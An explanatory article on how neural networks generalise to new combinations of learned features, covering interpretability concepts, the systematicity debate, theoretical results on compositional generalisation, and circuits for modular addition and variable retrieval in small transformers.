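# How neural networks generalise and combine learned features, and how this compares with human reasoning

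## What features, circuits and composition are

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its designers choose the operations, and training on examples sets the numbers those operations use, called parameters or weights. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and they often correctly answer questions that appear nowhere in their training text. Researchers call success on new inputs generalisation. They study it from the outside, by testing what a network gets right, and from the inside, by examining the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The second approach is called mechanistic interpretability.

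Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a training run into an architecture (the fixed sequence of operations), a dataset, an objective and a rule for updating the parameters. The objective, or loss, is a single number that is high when the outputs are poor. For a language model the data are passages of text, and the loss measures how little probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. A basic form of the update rule is

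θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the parameters after t updates, L is the loss and η is a small step size. The gradient, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter rises, so every update nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing in the rule mentions grammar, colours or cities. If a network comes to represent such things, it does so because many small adjustments that lowered the loss also built the representation. Nor is anything hidden: as Simon and colleagues point out, an experimenter can record every weight and every intermediate value. The difficulty lies in making sense of billions of them at once.

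### How a transformer works

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Each token position then carries a running vector, the residual stream, up through the layers of the network. Every layer reads the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the vectors after layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving aside a rescaling step:

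h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) holds the vectors from the initial lookup, and the other terms are the contributions of the two parts of each layer. Because each layer only adds to the sum, its contribution stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

Attention, the "Attn" term, moves information between positions. Each attention head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream at the query's position. In "cats chase dogs", a head at "dogs" can bring over information from "cats". The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of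 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (the original transformer set negative entries to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

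### Features, superposition and circuits

Some early interpretability work tried to give each neuron a meaning. This works for some neurons, but many respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore turned to features. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network, usually a direction in its activation space, that stands for some property of the input or of the planned output. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activity to predict the presence of its concept, and changes to that activity to cause matching changes in the model's behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of the activation space a feature and treat what it represents as a separate question for experiment. The difference matters in practice because an experimenter may be able to decode a property from activity that plays no part in producing the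 output.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions, and that an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature vectors, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with vectors of two numbers. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then the sentence "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. A later layer can check for "dogs" by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 2.6 × 2.0 + 1.5 × (−0.3) = 4.75. The same check on "jump" alone gives 0.66, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. An experimenter can also subtract the vector for "dogs", add the vector for another animal and observe whether the output changes accordingly.

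The stray 0.66 arises because the two directions are not quite perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but when d is large it has room for many more that are nearly so. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have neurons, with features sharing neurons. This causes interference like the 0.66, which stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, though researchers still dispute how far large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction describes well.

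A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that together carry out one computation. A well-known example uses two attention heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and, some lines later, "Ada" again. At "Lovelace", one head writes to the residual stream that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer has a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Lovelace" and copies it forward as the prediction. The same two heads can complete a repeated name that never occurred in training, because the operation depends on the repetition and very little on the name itself.

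### Memorising, generalising and composing

Suppose a network has to name the colour and shape in a picture. The colours are red, green and blue, and the shapes are circle, square and triangle, which makes nine pairs. The training set has a thousand pictures of every pair except blue triangles, of which it has none. It still includes blue circles and squares, and red and green triangles.

A network that has only memorised its training pictures gives the right answer for those pictures and no others, like a lookup table. A network that generalises to similar inputs also correctly names a red circle that is slightly larger, or further to the left, than any in training. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of parts that the network learned in other combinations. In this example, it means naming the blue triangle, a combination held out of training.

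Two different sets of features would work equally well on the eight familiar pairs. The network might have one feature for each pair, in which case it has no feature for a blue triangle. Or it might have three colour features and three shape features, so that a blue triangle activates "blue" and "triangle" together. An ordinary test set, with new pictures of the same eight pairs, cannot show which set the network has learned, so experimenters deliberately leave some combinations out of training.

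A network with reusable features can still fail on a combination held out of training. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word in a table. Its vectors approximately satisfied "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen", which looks like composition. But if the training text had left out the word "queen", training would not have moved its vector to the right place, however orderly the rest of the table was. They also cite an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen on networks that translated English sentences into representations of their meaning. When "hedgehog" had appeared in training only as the subject of a sentence, the networks often made errors on sentences in which it was the object.

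### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Plain addition doesn't record which word is the subject and which is the object. The vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the same sum in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" receive the same vector. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued more broadly against neural networks, or connectionist models, as theories of the mind.

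Fodor and Pylyshyn start from an observation they call systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and no native speaker of English can say one of these but not the other. A traveller using a phrase book, by contrast, can memorise one phrase without being able to produce a related one. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that thoughts must have parts. If the thought that John loves the girl consists of three parts in an arrangement, a mind that can build it has everything it needs to build the reverse. If each thought is an unstructured unit, having one gives no reason to expect the other.

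Fodor and Pylyshyn also anticipated the reply that a network could represent the thought with the features "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient". These features distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features would fix this, but the network would need about as many features as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols, much as electronic hardware runs a program. The psychological explanation would then be in terms of the symbols, and the network would only be the way they were implemented.

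Meeting the systematicity challenge requires an explanation, and good behaviour alone does not provide one. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table handles the language perfectly, but a table with one entry missing would be just as easy to write, so the table doesn't explain why every speaker should have all four sentences. A symbol system explains this by default, although someone could add a special rule that blocks one of the sentences.

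### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, agreed that systematicity needed explaining and denied that networks must lack the parts to explain it. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, had described a suitable method in 1987. It divides a structure into fillers, such as "cats" and "dogs", and roles, such as subject and object, and gives each filler and each role a vector of its own. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which yields a grid of numbers, the tensor product. Adding up the grids gives the code for the whole structure:

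f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

With the simplest role vectors, [1, 0] for subject and [0, 1] for object, binding writes the filler into the first or second column of the grid. "Cats chase dogs" then has "cats" in column one and "dogs" in column two, and "dogs chase cats" has the reverse. Role vectors with no zero entries spread each filler across the whole grid, but the fillers can still be recovered. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) describes how. Each role has an "unbinding" vector whose dot product with that role's vector is 1 and with every other role's vector is 0, so multiplying the grid by it leaves only that role's filler. Such vectors exist if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

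With 10,000 words and three roles, a network that used a separate feature for every word in every role would need 30,000 features. Binding needs 10,003 vectors, one for each word and each role, and one operation. It also gives a word a code as an object even if the network has only seen that word as a subject.

Smolensky showed that a network could represent structure like this, but not whether ordinary training produces such representations. McCoy and colleagues looked for them in several types of small network and in seven large language models. When they fitted a role-and-filler formula to each network's internal vectors and replaced the vectors with the formula's output, behaviour changed little. They also edited the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for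 "polite" describing the object and added the code for "polite" describing the subject. The model then responded as if the sentence had described the economists as polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 0.903.

For almost every network, the formula also predicted the codes of word-and-role pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting it, so the codes seem to follow a common rule. However, the networks had been trained on those pairs. The result therefore describes the form of the representations, and a network with such representations might still fail on pairs absent from its training. Finding the structure after training also does not explain why training should produce it. Goodale and Mascarenhas, whose paper appeared two months earlier, consider the challenge unmet because that kind of explanation is missing.

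### Latent reasoning and chain of thought

Combining parts can also take several steps, with the result of one step used as the input to the next. Asked for 3 × 4 + 5, a model may write "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 + 5 = 17", and then its answer. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. Once written, the 12 is part of the text, and attention can retrieve it like any other token. If the model outputs 17 straight away, any intermediate result exists only as activity in the residual stream, and one layer must write it in a form that a later layer can use. Latent reasoning means intermediate steps that the network computes internally and does not write out. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) also applies the term to models built to carry continuous vectors, instead of words, from step to step.

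A model can work through steps internally while also writing steps out, and the two need not match. Models often score higher when they write a chain of thought, but that does not establish that the text is the reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that prompting for written steps changes the amount of computation as well as the visible text, since every extra token means another run through the network. Researchers have to examine or alter the network's internal activity to find out how it reached an answer.

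When a trained network gets a new combination right, which of its features and circuits is it reusing, if any? Do people also reuse what they have learned when they understand a sentence they have never heard, or combine two facts they know?

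## What theory says about when new combinations are handled correctly

Many rules can fit the same training examples but disagree on other inputs, so a theory of compositional generalisation has to predict which rule a network will learn. For example, suppose an input has two parts, each either 0 or 1. The training examples are f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 1 and f(1,0) = 1, and the held-out combination is f(1,1). Addition, "or" and exclusive-or (which gives 1 when exactly one part is 1) all fit the training examples, but for f(1,1) addition gives 2, "or" gives 1 and exclusive-or gives 0.

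### Networks whose features stay fixed

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out what a simplified network, called a kernel model, does in such cases. The model turns each input into a fixed list of features and outputs their weighted sum, and training changes only the weights. Very wide networks behave approximately like this when their internal features hardly change during training. Many sets of weights may fit the training data, and of these, gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares.

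The theory also assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then exactly as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. Lippl and Stachenfeld regard this as the best case for composition, and prove that even here the model can only add up values, one for each part and for each combination of parts that occurred in training. With two parts, the output on a training example is

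f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term is specific to that pair and lets the model fit any training set. A pair absent from training has no such term, so the output is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

If the model in the opening example fits its three training examples with single-part values alone, its prediction for f(1,1) must be f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 2. This is right for addition and wrong for exclusive-or. It would also work for "or" if the model only had to sort inputs into two classes, since 2 is on the correct side of a cut-off at one half.

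Three examples cannot settle which rule is correct, so missing exclusive-or here is excusable. Failing at transitive equivalence is harder to excuse. Items A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to learn from labelled pairs whether two items match. If training shows that A matches B and B matches C, the model should also treat A and C as a match. Suppose training leaves out A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C. The model should score the first two pairs high and the last two low. But it scores a pair by adding a value for each item, so the scores for A–C and D–F add up to f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), and the scores for A–F and D–C add up to the same total. No choice of values can therefore make the first two scores high and the last two low. Ordering is easier because the model can give each item a rank and subtract to judge whether A ranks above C, and subtraction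 is a form of addition.

A kernel model can also go wrong on tasks that addition would solve. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each item stands for a hidden number from −4 to 4 and the correct output is the sum of two items. Training includes every pair in which at least one item is 0. Because small weights spread the work over all available features, the pair-specific term f₁₂ ends up supplying part of each training answer. On a new pair that part is missing, and the prediction is too small by a factor

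m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of items that training pairs with everything (1 in this case), and S measures how strongly the features represent single parts rather than pairs. S is at most 0.5, and at that value there are no pair features and m = 1. With S = 0.4, m is two thirds, so the model's answer to 3 + 1 is about 2.67. With the same S and p = 4, it would be about 3.56. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, since the model has learned the right rule but still partly memorised its examples.

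Their other failure, shortcut bias, arises when an incomplete training set makes an irrelevant cue look useful. Suppose an input has a context and two features, each feature points to category 1 or 2, and the context determines which feature counts. The hardest version of the task leaves out every input whose first feature points to category 2 and whose second points to category 1. The rule "context 1 means category 1, context 2 means category 2" is then right for two thirds of the remaining data but always wrong on the held-out inputs. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0%, depending on the geometry of their features.

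Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same tendencies in ordinary image networks trained on versions of these tasks made from handwritten digits and small photographs. Their predicted sums were too small, though less so with larger training sets, and their accuracy on the hardest context task was below chance. The features of the digit networks changed considerably during training, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them, and it predicted the direction of the effects better than their size.

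Learning new features can remove the additive limit. When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks on transitive equivalence, those that started with small weights changed their features and succeeded on new pairs, while those that started with large weights kept nearly the same features and failed. Each unit in the successful networks treated equivalent items identically, so a unit that learned to respond to A–B and B–C also responded to A–C. However, better features do not help much when the training data favour the wrong rule. Networks of this kind still used the shortcut in the hardest context task.

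### What the training data cover

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, start from the data and leave the model out of their definitions. Their main task has two steps. The network receives three tokens and has to output

f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

but training shows it only the tokens and the final answer, never the intermediate result f₁(x₁, x₂). Two fragments of input are functionally equivalent if the training data contain them in at least k shared contexts and the answer is the same in every one. An input is covered if one can get to it from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation within this coverage, an idea they also call the coverage principle.

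In the following made-up table, the cells with answers are training examples. All three rows refer to the same woman, Clara, whose name the network never sees.

| First two tokens | Third token: birthplace | Third token: employer | Third token: age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, mother | Lima | the bank | not covered |
| Ben, aunt | Lima | covered | not covered |
| Dan, boss | not covered | not covered | 52 |

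If one shared context is enough (k = 1), the matching birthplaces make "Ana, mother" and "Ben, aunt" equivalent. Swapping one for the other gives the bank as the employer of Ben's aunt. Nothing in the table connects Dan's boss with the other two rows, so even a person who had only this table could not fill in those cells. One shared birthplace is weak evidence of equivalence, because many people come from Lima, and a larger k requires more shared contexts.

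Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers on random tables with 50 tokens. With 10,000 training examples, every test input built from familiar steps was covered at k = 1, but the networks learned inputs with many shared contexts much sooner than those with few. On inputs outside the coverage, they stayed at chance, about one in 50. When the networks succeeded, fragments with the same intermediate result produced similar internal activity, and interventions showed that the outputs depended on this activity. The networks had therefore learned to represent the intermediate result, although they were trained only on final answers.

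This kind of generalisation needs a lot of data. For a two-step task with n tokens, Chang and colleagues prove that a learner limited to coverage needs a number of examples that grows as

n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k rises, so the requirement grows at least with the square of the number of tokens. The measured exponent was 2.26, which means that doubling the number of tokens calls for nearly five times as many examples. It stayed about the same when the researchers increased the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, roughly 20 times as many, and it was within the predicted range for Mamba, a different architecture. Training the networks to write out the intermediate results helped more. For three-step tasks it reduced the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

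Even ample data did not solve what Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity, where one token affects the answer by two routes. Suppose the third token in the example stands for the question of how to begin a letter to the woman. The answer, "Dear Aunt Clara", depends on who she is and also directly on the word "aunt". "Ana, mother" and "Ben, aunt" both still lead to Clara, but they are no longer interchangeable. On such a task, networks failed to generalise fully after training on about 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did little better. One network reached 96% after very long training, but it had formed a separate representation of each intermediate result for every value of the ambiguous token. Having the model write out the intermediate step improved accuracy but did not remove the problem.

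Chang and colleagues used random tables to rule out two other ways of generalising. The first uses a general property of a function. For example, someone who knows that the order of addition does not matter can get 5 + 3 from 3 + 5 without having seen 5 + 3 in any context. The second reuses one operation at several steps, so that a fact learned as the first step of one problem can serve as the second step of another. These two and functional equivalence are their three kinds of generalisation, and natural language offers opportunities for all of them.

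### When more data and larger models help

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied tasks in which one formula governs every combination. A "teacher" network has M modules, each a matrix of weights Θ, and a task description z selects up to K of them and sets their strengths. The correct output for an input x is

y = Ω ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + … + z_MΘ_Mx)

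where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and Ω is a final matrix common to all tasks. The student is a plain multilayer perceptron that receives x and some encoding of z. With 16 modules there are 560 ways to choose three, and the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with K.

Student networks trained on enough of these tasks also did well on combinations of modules not seen in training. With 16 modules and up to three per task, their predictions accounted for between 95% and 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held for six ways of encoding the task, including a description in words and a set of worked examples. Given enough data, larger students did better, even though they could also memorise more. The number of training tasks that students needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, and transformers needed fewer than perceptrons.

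The choice of training tasks also mattered. Students generalised badly if a module never appeared, or if the modules fell into two groups that never mixed. Having a few very rare modules also did harm, though having a few very common ones did not. A well-chosen training set can be quite small. In the robot experiments of *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), 16 of the 64 possible tasks included every pair of instruction elements. A robot trained on those 16 succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at new combinations, compared with an overall success rate of 78.6% after training on all 64.

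Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a compact general solution exists. To approximate the teacher's outputs to within an error ε, for bounded inputs and a fixed teacher size, a perceptron needs a number of neurons of order

1/√ε + M

Their proof builds such a network. Early neurons add up the weights of the selected modules, which takes a number of neurons proportional to M. The network then multiplies these sums by the entries of x, using the identity ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²]/4. ReLU neurons can approximate the squaring function with short straight lines, and about 1/√ε lines keep the error below ε. The same neurons handle every combination, whereas a network that memorised the combinations would need exponentially many neurons. The theorem does not show that gradient descent will find this solution. Redhardt and colleagues suspect that training favours it because it is so much simpler,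 but they leave proving this as an open question.

Trained students that generalised well did show signs of the solution. A linear decoder, which only takes weighted sums of the hidden activity, could recover which modules the task contained and how strongly, even when the task encoding had scrambled that information. Some students that received the module strengths directly lost them in deeper layers and generalised poorly. In four image generators, the concepts in a prompt were also easier to decode for the kinds of scene that the generators more often composed correctly.

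These findings are only correlations. In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use interventions to get closer to the cause. They score how consistently a network's internal activity responds when one part of the input changes, and prove that a high score limits the extra error on new combinations. Across four transformer designs tested on two language benchmarks, the score had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on new combinations.

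### Whether the coverage and scaling results conflict

In one set of experiments, increasing the number of parameters 20-fold did not change how fast the data requirement grew with the size of the task. In the other, larger models generalised better. These results are compatible. In both sets, networks generalised once they had enough of the right data, and the share of all combinations they needed shrank as the task grew. In the two-step task, the number of possible inputs grows as the cube of the number of tokens, while the number of examples needed grows roughly as the number of tokens to the power of 2.26. A larger model could also need somewhat fewer examples at every task size without changing this exponent.

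The tasks differ in how much one combination reveals about another. The entries in a random table are unrelated, so even a larger network cannot deduce an entry that the data do not determine. The teacher's modules always combine by weighted addition, so every training task gives evidence about the formula that governs the rest, and larger networks can help by approximating that formula.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) provides a check by varying the kind of part while keeping the way of combining parts the same. Transformers had to apply sequences of two to six functions to strings of letters. When the functions were random one-to-one substitutions of letters, models trained only on final outputs scored 0% on new sequences of functions of every length, while models trained to produce each intermediate output were nearly perfect.

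With operations such as sorting a string or picking out its vowels, many of the new sequences did the same thing as a sequence from training, so the models trained on final outputs often seemed to generalise. For instance, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking the letter first. Accuracy was 4% when Pruthi and colleagues divided the sequences so that no test sequence had even a weak equivalent in training, and 70% when every test sequence had one.

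Their result narrows what counts as a new combination, but it does not explain the success of Redhardt and colleagues, whose definition requires every task to be a different function. A more likely explanation is that the teacher's tasks vary smoothly. Tasks that share most of their modules tend to give related outputs, while swapping one random substitution for another can change every letter. If so, a network trained only on answers will generalise more easily when parts combine roughly by addition than when each step transforms the previous step's result.

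### Limits for large language models

None of the three theories describes how a large language model learns from ordinary text. The kernel theorem assumes fixed features, but pretraining changes them. The theorem may apply better to light fine-tuning, which kernel models describe well under some conditions, but Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models. Redhardt and colleagues could control coverage only because they had designed the tasks. They point out that nobody knows the underlying parts of real data or which training sets would cover them.

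Coverage is equally hard to apply. Chang and colleagues define it for fixed-length inputs with one-token answers, and they trained their networks only on whole problems of two or more steps. A language model also sees the individual facts on their own, in many wordings, and can use the other kinds of generalisation. Chang and colleagues suggest that gaps in coverage partly explain why larger language models are little better at combining two facts internally. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but their experiments on random tables cannot test it.

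A correct answer from a language model is no easier to interpret, because the training data may have included equivalent examples. Pruthi and colleagues further trained Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy on new programs rose substantially when the extra training had included other programs for the same function, and very little when it had not. The researchers chose the extra training data and knew which equivalents it contained, but they did not know what the pretraining data contained. The same uncertainty affects any test of a large model on supposedly new combinations. In small networks trained from scratch, researchers can control all of the training data and also examine the resulting circuits.

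## Small networks whose workings can be read in full

The best-known networks whose workings researchers have read in full perform modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, like hours on a clock. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. The complete table of answers is small, so researchers can train a network on part of it and test it on the rest.

### Grokking and the modular addition circuit

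In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not see its digits. In one run, the network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 updates, but it hardly generalised at all for the first 100,000 and needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation grokking. The delay mostly disappeared with larger training sets. With some formulas, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised their training examples, even when they had seen 95% of the table.

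Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. The trained network represents each number a as points on several circles, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is the number of times that counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the attention and MLP layers do with a standard identity and its counterpart for the sine:

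cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The output step gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct, and adds up the scores from several frequencies. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 there are three frequencies to use:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
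| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With the first frequency alone, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score nearly as high as the right answer, 2. With all three, the waves reinforce each other at 2 and largely cancel everywhere else. The network for modulus 113 relied on only five of its 56 possible frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five from its output, the loss rose considerably. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had slightly hurt performance.

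Because Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could also follow its growth during training. They removed the five frequencies at different stages and measured how much this hurt performance on the training examples. During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers and did not use these frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes it relied on them more and more as the wave circuit formed, but performance on new pairs stayed poor because the memorised answers still interfered. Weight decay, a part of the update rule that keeps shrinking every weight, then removed the memorised answers, and test performance rose suddenly. In these experiments, networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. Power and colleagues had seen grokking without weight decay, so it cannot be the only cause.

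*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from, using a simpler network with no attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest, and with its input and output weights best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. A single neuron then gives noisy scores, but most of the noise cancels across many neurons whose waves start at different points. He, Wang and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the network, some noise always remains in the scores for the answers reached by doubling either input. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are proportional to 2.5 for the correct answer, 2, to 0.75 for both 3 (5 + 5) and 1 (4 + 4), and to −1 for the rest.

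### How far the wave circuit extends

Multiplication modulo a prime can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁹, which equals 3³, or 6. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 learns to multiply this way, using a trigonometric method to add the exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same method of addition in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

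The details vary between networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), studied a wider class of operations that includes the reordering of objects. They found that one family of circuits covered all their networks, but each network learned arbitrary members of it, in an arbitrary order. According to earlier work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), training settings can also change the kind of circuit a network learns for the same task.

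Waves also require symbols with fixed meanings. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer on lists of equations in which each letter's meaning changed from one list to the next. The network could not store a letter's place on a circle, and instead learned rules about the equations. It copied the answer from an identical or reversed equation, recognised the element that leaves others unchanged (as 0 does in addition), and ruled out answers that other equations had already used. All its training equations came from groups, a family of algebraic systems that includes modular addition. The network was nearly perfect on eight-element groups absent from its training, but it did worse on some systems that obey fewer rules than groups do. It also scored only about 60% on problems solvable by chaining several equations together.

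### Induction heads

Copying an earlier answer resembles what the circuit that completes "Ada" with "Lovelace" does. The second attention head in that circuit is called an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where they can use only the repetition and not their knowledge of common phrases.

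Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed in a short period early on, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning). In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced this ability. In large models, the evidence linking the heads to in-context learning was mainly correlational.

Later experiments removed induction heads from somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), this reduced predictions of artificial sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. However, induction heads matter less for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt than Olsson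 and colleagues had proposed. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared 12 language models and found that this ability depends mainly on heads that compute a code for the task, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads began as induction heads and changed during training.

### Looking up a number and adding it

Does ordinary training join two such circuits together? Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, gave a two-layer transformer a task that requires both retrieval and modular addition. A typical input, without the random padding that they inserted between items, is

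c 1 f 17 a 42 + f 19 =

This example assigns values to three variables, and the task is to find f + 19, which is 36. There are 12 variables in total, the modulus is 59, and a sum can contain zero, one or two variables.

Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from training, in every form. If 1 + 3 was held out, the network was not trained on c + 3 with c set to 1 either. They also restricted some variables to one side of the sum during training, then tested them on the other side.

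In the trained network, the example above goes through three stages:

1. In the first attention layer, the position that holds 17 attends to the f just before it and adds a code for f to its own vector, which links the value to its variable. The "=" position attends to the two items in the sum, f and 19.
2. In the second attention layer, the code for f at the "=" position matches the code for f stored with 17. The "=" position therefore attends to 17 and copies it, and also copies 19.
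3. The MLP receives the two number codes added together and computes 36 with the same kind of waves as in the earlier networks.

The retrieval part is a modified induction head. An ordinary induction head copies the retrieved token into the output, but this one passes it to the addition circuit. If the question is just 17 + 19, the second layer copies both numbers from the sum itself, and the MLP receives almost the same vector as before.

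The network scored 99.4% on held-out number pairs and 99.6% on variables in held-out positions. Exoo and colleagues also isolated the addition circuit by feeding number codes straight into the MLP, without the attention patterns that normally select them. The circuit was 99.94% accurate across all pairs of numbers. To solve the held-out pairs, the network had to learn the regularity of addition itself. It could not have solved them by swapping equivalent fragments, the mechanism that Chang and colleagues studied in random tables, because no two different numbers give the same result when added to a third.

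The network first learned to add plain numbers, within about 5,000 steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the attention layers began to retrieve variables correctly, and accuracy on sums with variables jumped. The network still failed when one variable, b, was in its held-out position, but that error disappeared between steps 14,500 and 16,000. A second run had similar jumps at different times, and a different variable caused the delay.

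Generalisation also depended on the mix of training data. Networks needed to see about a quarter of all pairs of plain numbers to handle new pairs. They needed roughly one two-variable example for every five examples with plain numbers to handle sums of two variables in general. Below that ratio, they did not learn to do so within 30,000 training steps, even though they had plenty of practice at adding.

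Exoo and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of the network that suggests why retrieval connects to the existing addition circuit. The theorem assumes that the MLP can already add and that the first layer already links values to variables. Under these assumptions, the first gradient step on one-variable examples mainly strengthens attention from each variable to its assigned value, because this gives the MLP the right number and so lowers the loss. The theorem therefore explains how the last connection forms, but not how the rest of the circuit does.

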